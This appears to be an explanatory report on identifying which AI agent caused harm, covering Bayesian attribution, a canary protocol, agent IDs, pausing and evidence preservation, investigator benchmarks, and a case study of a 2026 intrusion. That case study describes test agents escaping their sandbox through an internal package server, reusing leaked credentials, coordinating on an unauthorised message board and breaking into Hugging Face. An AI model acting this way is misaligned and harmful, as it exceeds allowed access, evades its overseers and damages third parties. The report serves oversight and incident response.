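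Now suppose both agents would read the file with probability 0.8. The odds of A against C are then multiplied by 1 whether somebody reads the file (0.8 / 0.8) or nobody does (0.2 / 0.2), so A stays at 10% and we learn nothing from the test. Many obvious checks have the same problem. For example, asking each agent whether it created the administrator account is nearly worthless if a guilty agent and an innocent one would both say no.

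A test that can't separate A from C may still provide evidence against other explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* discusses a murder suspect who was seen driving into a small town before the killing. The prosecution says he went there to kill, and the defence says he was visiting his mother. The sighting is equally probable on both accounts, but it counts heavily against the possibility that he was never in the town. Similarly, proof that the culprit used a password known to both A and C would not change the odds between them, but it would count against B and an outside intruder.

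De Kleer and Williams made some simplifying assumptions that an investigator of agents has to keep in mind. They assumed that every measurement takes the same time and effort, whereas planting a marker file takes minutes and a thousand reruns may take a week. They looked only one step ahead, because working out the best sequence of tests takes too much computation. This can undervalue a test that is useful only together with another, such as finding the key to an encrypted log. They also assumed that measuring a device doesn't change it, but an agent that finds a marker file may recognise it as a trap and behave differently from then on.

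### The canary protocol

A marker is much more informative if somebody can look up which model received it. This is the idea behind the canary protocol of Chocron and colleagues, the strongest test of this kind so far. Besides the agent, its operator and the victim, the protocol involves the vendor that hosts the model and an *authority*, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, that acts for the victim. It has four steps:

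1. The authority chooses one or more canaries at random, keeps the choice secret, and puts them where the agent will read them. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply write to it. Otherwise it has to predict which page or server the agent will visit next.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the content and sends the canaries, with a narrow time window, to each participating vendor.
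3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. A session is one continuous series of exchanges between an agent and a model.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions that match and looks up their accounts. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the result to the authority for legal proceedings.

If the authority guesses wrong about where the agent will go, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing, but no innocent customer comes under suspicion.

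The protocol works without the operator's cooperation, but it requires logs and an honest vendor that keeps the request secret from the operator. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, which is ample for a search made soon after the agent has read the canary. But Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing, and a search can't find those customers' agents.

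The simplest canary is a random code. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code that reached a model's input, and a long random code will practically never turn up elsewhere by accident. But the code may not reach the model, because many agents summarise a web page before the model sees it. Codes in visible text usually survived the summarising.

For operators who may be trying to avoid detection, the researchers instead used combinations of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood, a topic and a habit of speech. Each property is common, but few sessions in a given minute will have all of them. The vendor reports a match when a classifier finds enough of the properties.

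| Setting | Properties required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations, stricter | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.2% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages, stricter | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

An operator who knows about the method can sharply reduce detection by tampering with what the agent reads, although this also tends to make the agent worse at its task.

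Even a low false-match rate can produce many false matches when the vendor searches many conversations. Suppose 10,000 conversations were active in the window and one was the culprit's. At a false-match rate of 1.5%, the vendor would find about 150 unrelated conversations as well as the culprit's, so each match would have less than a 1% chance of being right. The stricter rule would leave about 20 unrelated conversations but miss the culprit's one time in five. Sending a second message with new properties would help a good deal, since only about two of the 150 would match again if the errors were independent. The errors may not be independent, because a long conversation with many topics could match almost anything.

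The experiments also did not closely match real use. A small model generated the conversations, and the false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Chocron and colleagues say vendors should set the threshold according to how much harm a false match would do.

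The largest gap is that an operator who runs a model on their own machines has no vendor, so nobody else holds logs to search. A search that finds nothing is evidence of such an operator, but weak evidence unless most vendors took part. Suppose the initial chance that the agent used a self-hosted model is one in five, and that a random code reaches a hosted model nine times in ten. If every vendor searched and found nothing, the chance of a self-hosted model would rise to 71%. If the vendors that searched served only half of all hosted agents, it would rise to only 31%.

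The company is in a better position than most victims because it runs the suspect agents itself. It could ask the cloud provider to answer E4, the request for more capacity, with a message containing a random reference number, then search for that number in the records of what each agent's model received. If the number has a 90% chance of reaching the culprit's model, the test should yield 0.42 of the 0.47 bits, far more than the marker file. The result would identify the agent that reads the provider's replies, which is strong evidence about who sent the request but weaker evidence about who created the administrator account.

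### Identifying agents in advance

None of this would be necessary if every agent carried an identifier that others could check. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching identifiers to outputs such as purchases, so that an investigator could trace an action to an agent and to its user and developer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving one to each instance of an AI system, much as each aircraft has a registration. Chan and colleagues add that an identifier could link an agent to the helpers it creates, which a service's ordinary login tokens can't do. With such a scheme, investigators could have identified the agent behind the payment in the company's case from the start.

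The main objection is privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to people could expose those people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make others less willing to express new ideas. A leaked record of which services an agent uses would also show attackers where to plant malicious instructions for it. The canary protocol avoids some of these risks because nobody has to disclose anything until an incident occurs.

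China is trying to keep the link between agent and owner while hiding it from businesses. In June, Cao reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026) that new national standards include a unified identity system for agents. In September, a centre that registers agents and checks their identities began trial operation in Xiamen, the second city to have one, after Beijing, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026).

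He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a separate national system that they helped to build. The public security ministry knows which person a reference number belongs to, and the State Information Center knows which agents belong to that number, but neither has the other's records. Businesses see only that a real person or organisation stands behind the agent. To identify the owner, a legal authority has to compel both agencies to disclose their records.

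He and colleagues acknowledge that this protects people only as far as the law restrains the authorities, since both agencies belong to the same state. They also note that helpers sharing a parent agent's key sign their actions exactly as the parent does, so the signature identifies the group but not the helper that acted.

Registration was voluntary when they wrote, and an operator who wants to cause harm has little reason to volunteer. Identifiers can also be stolen, which weakens them as evidence, just as forgery weakens signatures. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. For now, these schemes are more promising inside one organisation, which can block unregistered agents from running.

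### When to pause an agent

The company can act before it knows which agent is responsible. Suppose pausing a harmless agent causes a loss of 1 unit and leaving the guilty one running causes a loss of 50. If an agent is guilty with probability p, the expected loss is 50p from leaving it running and 1 − p from pausing it. Pausing has the smaller expected loss when p is above 1/51, or about 2%.

| Candidate | Probability of guilt | Expected cost of leaving it running | Expected cost of pausing it |
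|---|---|---|---|
| C (research) | 89% | 44.6 | 0.1 |
| A (coding) | 9% | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| B (purchasing) | 1.8% | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The company should pause C and A, although A is probably innocent. B falls just short of the threshold for pausing, but the company shouldn't rely on that result, because B would cross the threshold if the chance that it had access to the build server were 0.0012 instead of 0.001.

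These probabilities also assume a single culprit, but the decision to pause B depends on whether B is rogue at all, alone or with others. If several agents may be involved and each goes rogue independently, the probability that B is rogue is about 4%. If A and B share the flawed model described earlier, it is about 34%. The company should pause B in both cases, unless it has good reason to believe that only one agent was responsible.

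The company should check its cost estimates as carefully as its probabilities. If pausing A would stop all software releases and cost 10 instead of 1, the threshold for pausing A would rise to 10/60, or about 17%, and the company should leave A running. Rather than pause A, it could remove A's access to the build server and let it do other work.

Some measures help no matter who the culprit is. Disabling the new administrator account and blocking payments to the cloud provider would hinder A, B, C or an outside intruder, so the company can do both before calculating anything.

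Which tests are worth running also depends on the decision to be made. In the simplified example, checking the marker file would leave A's probability at either 47% or 2.4%. Both are above the threshold for pausing A, so the company would pause it either way, and the 0.16 bits gained from the file wouldn't help with that decision. They could matter a great deal when deciding whether to accuse C, whose probability would move to 53% or 98%. De Kleer and Williams's rule measures how much an investigator would learn from a test, but the investigator still has to ask whether any result would change what they do.

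### Accusation and liability

The threshold for a public accusation depends on the same comparison, but the possible harms are very different. The company can restart an innocent agent in minutes, but it can't fully retract a false public claim that a supplier's research agent broke into its systems. Once the agent is on hold, waiting another week may do the company little harm.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for accusing an agent is 10/11, or about 91%. C, at 89%, would be just below it, so the company can be right to pause C at once without naming it in public. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping a diagnosis when one candidate reaches about 90%, and raising that figure when a mistake would be costly. A company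 that sees a false accusation as 50 times as bad as a missed one should wait for 98%.

With a threshold of 91%, fewer than one accusation in eleven may be false, because most correct accusations may rest on much stronger evidence than the minimum. The error rate could also be far higher if the probabilities are wrong, as they were in the case against Lucia de Berk.

The law sets the standard of proof for legal liability, and the company can't adjust it to suit its own circumstances. In many countries, a civil claimant has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires much more. Even for a civil claim, an 89% chance that C caused the incidents may not be enough, because a court has to decide whether a person or an organisation is responsible, and C is neither. Suppose that, if C did cause them, there is a 55% chance that its supplier had been negligent.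 The chance that both are true is then only 49%. Courts often consider each element of a claim separately instead of multiplying, but they still need evidence for every one.

Evidence about responsibility often covers only part of a chain of agents. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent gives a task to another, which uses an outside tool to fetch sensitive data. The log records the second agent's actions but not the first agent's request. A company can pause both agents without knowing about the request, but a court would find it harder to assign liability without that information. Even an agent's registered owner may be a stand-in, and He and colleagues point out that identifying a definite legal person isn't the same as identifying the responsible one.

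### Stopping an agent without losing the evidence

Shutting an agent down can destroy the best evidence about it. *So You Think You've Been Compromised*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that a shutdown erases some of the most important traces. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, advises investigators to copy a machine's memory before its disk and to put off software updates and virus scans that might overwrite evidence.

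Agents leave additional traces of this kind. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) ranks them by how quickly they disappear. The memory of the chips running the model disappears first, followed by the *context window* (the text the model was working from when it acted) and then the harness's working memory. Saved records of the agent's actions last longer. The shortest-lived traces may explain the most, but investigators can seldom recover them unless someone set up logging before the incident.

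Restarting the agent doesn't restore its context. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined OpenClaw, the program behind MJ Rathbun. OpenClaw instructs agents to read their two most recent daily memory files at the start of each session, so an agent restarted a week after an incident might begin with quite different information. The session transcript marks where the harness replaced older text with a summary, so an investigator can at least tell where the agent's knowledge may have changed.

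For these reasons, the company should freeze C and A before ending any process. It can suspend the programs, cut their network connections, copy their memory and logs, and revoke their passwords. It should freeze both agents at the same moment, because if they are working together, one may start deleting files when the other stops responding.

Waiting also has advantages. Portland State University's course notes, *Incident Response*, weigh the continuing damage against the risk of alerting an attacker and the value of watching for longer. A canary works only on an agent that is still reading, so the company might block C's spending and let it run for an hour while waiting for the provider's reply. Because C is 89% likely to be the cause and leaving it running carries a loss of 50, the company would need to be confident that the block works.

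A pause can also serve as a test, if the company restarts the agents one at a time. While C and A are both on hold, a quiet week is equally likely whichever of them was guilty, so it doesn't help identify which one was. Suppose the company then restarts only A and monitors it closely, and a guilty A would cause a visible incident on half of all days. After three quiet days, the probability that A is guilty would fall from 10% to about 1.4%, below the threshold for pausing it. This calculation assumes that a guilty A would behave as before, which might not be true if it has noticed the monitoring.

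## How accurate human and AI investigators are

Bayes' rule takes care of the arithmetic once an investigator has written down some likelihoods, but few professional investigators do. Intelligence analysts, who compare rival explanations for a living, often learn a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) instead. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described it in a 1999 book, and British and American government handbooks recommend it. It has eight steps:

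1. List all the plausible hypotheses.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows. Work across each row, rating how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, for example from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish the hypotheses.
5. Add up the negative ratings only. The hypothesis with the least inconsistent evidence wins.
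6. Check whether the result depends on a few items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the losers.
8. Say what future evidence would change the conclusion.

Several of these steps would help the company. Working across a row makes an analyst ask how well each agent explains the same incident, and the fourth step would remove the deleted log entries, which fit A, B and C equally well. The scoring is the weak part. Suppose the company's analysts rate a likelihood below 0.05 as −2, one between 0.05 and 0.1 as −1, and anything higher as +1:

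| Incident | A (coding) | B (purchasing) | C (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: new administrator account | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| E2: payment to cloud provider | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| E3: deleted log entries | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| E4: request for more capacity | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −3 | −2 | −1 |

ACH correctly puts C first, but it puts B ahead of A, although A is five times as probable as B. The lowest possible rating is −2, so B's one chance in a thousand of creating the account counts the same as A's one chance in fifty of making the payment. Adding up the ratings would give the same ranking as Bayes' rule with equal priors if each rating were the logarithm of a likelihood, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the likelihoods.

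ACH also ignores evidence in a hypothesis's favour. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, compare a hypothesis with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 to one with ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH favours the second because its only negative rating is closer to zero. But if the ratings from +2 down to −2 stand for likelihoods of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the evidence is 13 times as probable under the first hypothesis.

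ACH has no step for weighing prior probabilities, so A and C would still score −3 and −1 even if the company ran far more coding agents than research agents.

### Trials with intelligence analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 UK intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly chose half to take a half-day course in ACH and use it on the task. The other half had no ACH training and could use any approach they liked.

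The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the region's population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts learned which of 12 characteristics the man had, such as speaking a particular language, and how common each was in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda. An analyst who ignored the sizes of the tribes would give the Acanda and the Conda roughly a third each, even though the Acanda are the least likely.

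*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work to see how they had reached their answers. Some totals are below 25 because the researchers couldn't classify every analyst on every measure.

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
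| Considered how well the evidence distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on particular items | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so neither group did much better than chance at choosing the tribe. The ACH group was better at judging which evidence was useful, but Mandel and colleagues found that its probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate than the untrained group's.

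Both groups also gave hypotheses too much probability when they considered them separately. For example, the Acanda and the Conda were the two hostile tribes, and analysts tended to give them a higher total probability than "a hostile tribe". The company could make the same mistake when it splits up its catch-all hypothesis, O, so the prior of each new hypothesis has to be subtracted from O's.

In a later trial (*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, 2023), Karvetski and Mandel gave people evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. They again found no sign that ACH improved probability judgements. People using ACH also gave weight to evidence that didn't really distinguish the hypotheses, although the method includes a step for removing it.

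A 2017 review judged ACH effective and its evidence base highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because most of the earlier studies were small and few measured accuracy. One study of 24 people found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only in those with no experience as analysts.

A better defence of ACH is that few of the analysts in the 2018 trial followed the method. Only 5 of the 25 relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as ACH requires, and 19 also counted supporting evidence. The trial is therefore better evidence of how ACH works when people use it after half a day's training than of how it works when done properly. But most organisations would probably use it as these analysts did.

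Defenders of ACH can also say that the task left out the work ACH is best at. The task supplied all four hypotheses, all the evidence and every likelihood, and it guaranteed that the man had told the truth. A real investigator has to find the hypotheses and estimate the likelihoods, and a matrix may well help with that. The trials are a good reason not to use ACH's scoring to decide between A and C, but the company could still draw the matrix and write likelihoods in it.

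### Correcting and averaging judgements

Mandel and colleagues had much more success with two statistical corrections. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the analysts' answers. Together, these steps reduced the average error by 61%.

The company could do the same. Suppose an analyst gives C 80%, A 30%, B 20% and O 10%, which adds up to 140%. Dividing each figure by 1.4 gives 57%, 21%, 14% and 7%. The company would then average these with figures from colleagues who had worked separately.

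Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not mistakes that most people make. In the tribe experiment, for example, 34 of the 50 analysts ignored the sizes of the tribes. Averaging also can't add a suspect that nobody thought of.

### Who&When

Researchers have mostly tested AI investigators on ordinary failures, in which several agents work on a task together and get it wrong, and the investigator has to work out whose mistake caused the failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes the 184 logs of failed runs in the best-known test, Who&When (2025). Of these, 126 come from systems that a program assembled, and 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed. Human experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log.

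The test defines responsibility by *counterfactual correction*. A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with everything before it unchanged and everything after it free to adjust. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts, and the agent that took it is responsible.

This definition doesn't work when either of two errors would have caused the failure alone. Suppose A and C had each created an administrator account on the build server. Correcting one action would have left the other account in place, so neither action would be decisive, although either was enough to do the harm.

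In the first tests, the best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Most of the systems are small, which makes the figure for agents less impressive. *POIROT* (2026) uses 121 of the automatically assembled systems, and 23 of those have two agents, 89 have three and 9 have four. Picking an agent at random would be right in about 36% of them.

Scores have risen a good deal since then. The table gives the best results from two October 2026 papers, *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang) and *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues). It includes two newer tests, Who&When Pro and TraceElephant. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, which gives the investigator a fuller record of each run.

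| Test | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 58 | 68% (CoEvo-RSI) | 31% (BLADE) |
| Who&When, automatically assembled | 126 | 68% (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 54% (BLADE) |
| Who&When Pro | 1,750 | 69% (CoEvo-RSI) | 72% (Qwen3.8-Max) |
| TraceElephant | 219 | 71% (CoEvo-RSI) | 38% (small model trained by reinforcement learning) |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max are general-purpose models that read the log and answer. Su and colleagues' method, CoEvo-RSI, starts with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Over ten rounds, another AI system rewrites the small model's harness and retrains the model on its own correct diagnoses, going back to earlier versions when they work better. This raised the small model's accuracy in naming the agent from 38% to 68% on the Magentic-One runs.

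BLADE examines how agents use information they receive from one another. In one of the failed runs, a program correctly worked out that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Knowing that the answer came from the program's output would not show who was at fault, because the output was correct. BLADE therefore works in three stages:

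1. It estimates which earlier steps each step relied on.
2. It checks whether the agent used that information properly, and labels errors as new, passed on or repaired.
3. It gives these findings to a model that reads the whole log and may choose any step, including one with no finding against it.

Guo and colleagues found that the first stage alone only sometimes helped. Adding the second stage raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs they tried. These gains are modest. On the 58 Magentic-One runs, repeatedly halving the log until one step remained did as well as BLADE.

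### Scores without understanding

Some of these scores may reflect regularities in the tests more than good diagnosis. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that often failed by giving up too early. On three sets of these failures, a rule that always named the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time, because the labels usually marked the point where the agent gave up.

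They also replayed 596 failures to look for an action that had made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 (11%). In the rest, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped, so the choice of "decisive step" was a matter of convention. Among the failures with a confirmed decisive step, the accuracy of the last-step rule fell almost to chance.

In the original results on Who&When's Magentic-One runs, the best method identified the correct step 8.8% of the time, while always naming the last step would have scored 12%. On the automatically assembled systems, the best simple rule of this kind scores 16%. BLADE's 31% and 54% are well above these figures, so there has been real progress since 2025.

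Who&When Pro uses deliberately created failures, so there is no argument about what caused each one. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. However, inserted errors seem to be easier to spot than natural ones. When BLADE reported that an agent had introduced an error at some step, that step was the decisive one 60% of the time in Who&When Pro's Magentic-One runs and only 12% of the time in the original Who&When.

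The records of those runs can also reveal the inserted error, so an investigator can score well without diagnosing anything. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, Guo and colleagues could find the error by comparing two copies of the same instructions, because only one had been changed. They removed the telltale copy before testing.

Many failures also have more than one cause. Naagarajan and Streif report that in another collection of 143 agent logs, 81% contained several errors, with an average of four per log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by collecting several experts' views on each failure, along with their reasons. *POIROT* includes tests with several faulty parts and counts an answer as correct only if it names exactly the right set. Those tests are closer to the company's problem of deciding whether C alone or A and B together caused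 the incidents.

In other ways, all these tests differ greatly from naming a rogue agent. Their logs record which agent took each step, so an investigator who finds the decisive step can look up the agent. The company knows which acts did the harm, but not which agent carried them out. The tests also use logs that nobody has falsified, and the culprit is always one of the agents in them. An accuracy of 68% on Who&When is therefore weak evidence of how often the same system would choose correctly between A, B and C. The skill that BLADE measures, telling a new error from one passed on, would be more useful once the company had identified the agent, for example to find out whether C had acted on another agent's instructions.

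### Tracing computing failures

ITBench, a test from IBM and others, is closer to the company's problem because the investigator has to search for the evidence. When alarms go off in a large cloud system, the investigator has to find the original fault among thousands of logs and measurements. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a search for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the alarms, much like Reiter's diagnoses.

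They tested agents that use *ReAct*, a common design in which a model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. The best earlier ReAct agent found only 13.81% of the true causes in a single attempt. Jha and colleagues' own version did considerably better with some models, but it had the same kinds of weakness:

- It often failed to follow the connections from a faulty component to the one that had caused the fault.
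- It often never retrieved the evidence it needed. It seldom ignored evidence it had in front of it.
- It held on to early mistakes. Putting the same information in a better order improved its consistency by 14–70%, depending on the model.
- It abandoned plans and repeated the same tool calls.

Their alternative, EoG (Explanations over Graphs), keeps an explicit map of which components depend on which. An ordinary program decides where to look next and keeps records. The model looks at one component at a time and labels it as the origin of the problem, a symptom, healthy or undecided. If a label changes, the program sends the model back to the neighbouring components.

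In one of their examples, a flash sale on a website sent unusually heavy traffic through a chain of services to a database, which ran out of memory. The database looked like the origin of the failure, and the investigator would have blamed it if the first label had not been revised. Restarting the database would have helped only until its memory filled up again.

Jha and colleagues ran each method three times on 35 failures. The table shows what share of the true causes each method found, first counting a cause if any run found it, and then only if at least two did.

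| Model | ReAct, any run | ReAct, most runs | EoG, any run | EoG, most runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 11% | 91% | 89% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 29% | 91% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 74% | 97% | 94% |

The "most runs" columns matter more to an investigator, who doesn't know the answer, so can't tell which of three conflicting runs is right. These figures include no penalty for blaming healthy components, but EoG scored only two to six points lower on a measure that includes one.

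With these three models, a ReAct agent told to follow the same procedure found at most 3% of the causes in most runs. The improvement came from having a separate program keep track of the search. Revising labels contributed less, raising the share of causes EoG found with GPT-5.1 from 83% to 89%. The models in these tests date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

The company could draw a similar map of which agents can reach which systems, but it would lack routes that nobody had recorded. EoG can add missing connections when it finds signs of them in the logs, as it did between two services in the flash-sale example. Jha and colleagues found that removing one type of record made no significant difference, because the others contained much the same information. But a rogue agent trying to hide, unlike a faulty database, would attempt to delete every type of record.

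Investigations of deliberate attacks come closer still. In Yan, An and colleagues' *ProvAgent* (2026), AI agents suggest steps that may be missing from the account of an attack, then search system logs for evidence of them. On recorded attacks, they reconstructed nearly everything the attackers had done, for as little as $0.06 a day. However, Yan and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the logs, which the company can't assume after E3. In a real case, the Hugging Face intrusion, METR's analysis agents made errors.

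If the company uses an AI investigator, it shouldn't multiply the investigator's verdict into the odds as if it were a fifth incident, because the verdict rests on the same evidence as the company's own calculation. Before using the investigator, the company should test it on staged incidents whose culprit is known. Some of these should have missing log entries, and some should be caused by an agent that isn't on the list.

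## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, worked out that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it took several more days for anyone to work out whose agent it was. Hugging Face had records of the attack and OpenAI had records of the agents, but at first neither knew that the other's records were relevant.

### What Hugging Face could infer on 16 July

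Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish, mostly over a weekend. The company reported several observations that pointed to an agent:

- Its log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events.
- The actions came from a swarm of short-lived *sandboxes*, isolated environments for running programs.
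- The attacker's control system kept moving itself between public services.
- The software appeared to be built on a harness for security research.

The number of events is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary malware can also perform thousands of automated actions. The resemblance to an agent harness is better evidence, and the guess based on it was a good one, since the agents had been working on a security exercise. But an agent acting on its own and an agent whose operator had ordered the break-in could have left the same records.

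Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible. It mentioned two possibilities: a hosted model that someone had *jailbroken* (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) and an unrestricted model with downloadable weights. Neither was right, because the agents belonged to a developer that was testing its own models with some safeguards switched off. This is an example of van Fraassen's bad lot, where the true explanation isn't among those considered. Hugging Face accused no one, so it avoided the worst consequence, a false accusation.

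The press had no better candidates. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* noted that the company had not publicly attributed the attack. On 20 July, Fortune (2026) mentioned another autonomous attacker, Jadepuffer, as background but not as a suspect. The security company Sysdig had linked Jadepuffer to ransomware earlier that month. Jadepuffer would have been an unlikely suspect, because a ransomware attacker normally demands money and Hugging Face had reported no demand.

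### What OpenAI could have inferred

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet suspect its own agents, although it had a good deal of evidence against them.

The agents had been attempting ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a *flag*. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install software through an internal server called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI staff had traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run on 27 June. On 5 July they found that someone had taken over Artifactory, and they took it offline. In May, agents in earlier training runs had used leaked Hugging Face credentials.

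Hugging Face's description of a swarm of sandboxes running security software therefore fitted OpenAI's tests quite well. It would also have fitted other organisations' security tests, so it gave OpenAI a reason to check its logs but was not proof of anything. OpenAI reports that the incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' communication with one another. It acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

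### 19 and 20 July

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory. Staff linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests that day, but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

The investigation led OpenAI's staff to a storage account at an outside company that OpenAI's report calls Organization 1. The agents had been using the account to store stolen data and attack tools. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this request is how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because an attacker had taken them. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

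Each of these matches could have had another explanation:

| Match | How it could arise if the two cases were unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two stolen credentials | Some Hugging Face credentials were publicly exposed, so two intruders could have found the same ones |
| The storage account | Its login details were also public, so two intruders could have used it |
| The name of OpenAI's server | OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its systems might have appeared in innocent traffic |

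The three matches together are very hard to explain as coincidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations could have run the attack and were equally likely to have done so. If each match had a one in fifty chance of arising by coincidence, independently of the others, the three together would favour OpenAI by 125,000 to 1. The probability that OpenAI ran the attack would rise from 0.1% to 99%. The first two matches may not be independent, because an intruder who found one set of leaked details might well find the other. If the second match had a one in five chance given the first, the ratio would be 12,500 to 1 and the probability would still be 93%.

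A resemblance in style could not have achieved this. The most favourable likelihood ratio for a fingerprint in the earlier calculations was about 80, which would have raised OpenAI's probability to only 7%. Style also can't distinguish two operators that use the same model and harness. The main model was unreleased, so nobody outside OpenAI could have trained a classifier to recognise it. The canary protocol is intended to create a match as specific as a stolen credential.

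A shared credential links two events but doesn't prove that the same agent caused both. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain control of the server. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. An investigator who assumed that every agent with the keys had taken part in the intrusion would have blamed a third model as well.

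### Which models were involved

OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. It attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, and a more capable "pre-release" model that it did not name. A week later it clarified that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Until then, anyone trying to identify the second model could reasonably have suspected that it was OpenAI's next product.

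Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, then investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. In a report METR published on 26 August, they estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the internal model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

These figures show each model's share of the attackers, not how likely each model was to attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board on Artifactory, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It counts each run separately, so these are instances in the sense used earlier. Its main set of transcripts from the board contained 1,074 runs of the internal model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol, that would be 35 runs, or 29% of the Sol runs on the board.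 The other 665 attackers would be 62% of the internal model's runs.

So the internal model may have been about twice as likely to join once it had found the board. But the percentages are rounded, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to use the board. To compare how often each model attacked overall, an investigator would also need to know how many runs OpenAI had started with each model. METR gives only a combined figure of tens of thousands for all models.

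OpenAI reports that agents running the internal model carried out the main sequence of steps in the break-in. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did less, although one repeated a successful attack on a different Hugging Face machine and others read small amounts of private data. The intrusion would probably still have happened without GPT-5.6 Sol. It is harder to say what GPT-5.6 Sol would have done without the internal model, because its agents could use discoveries that other agents had posted.

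### Tracing messages to their writers

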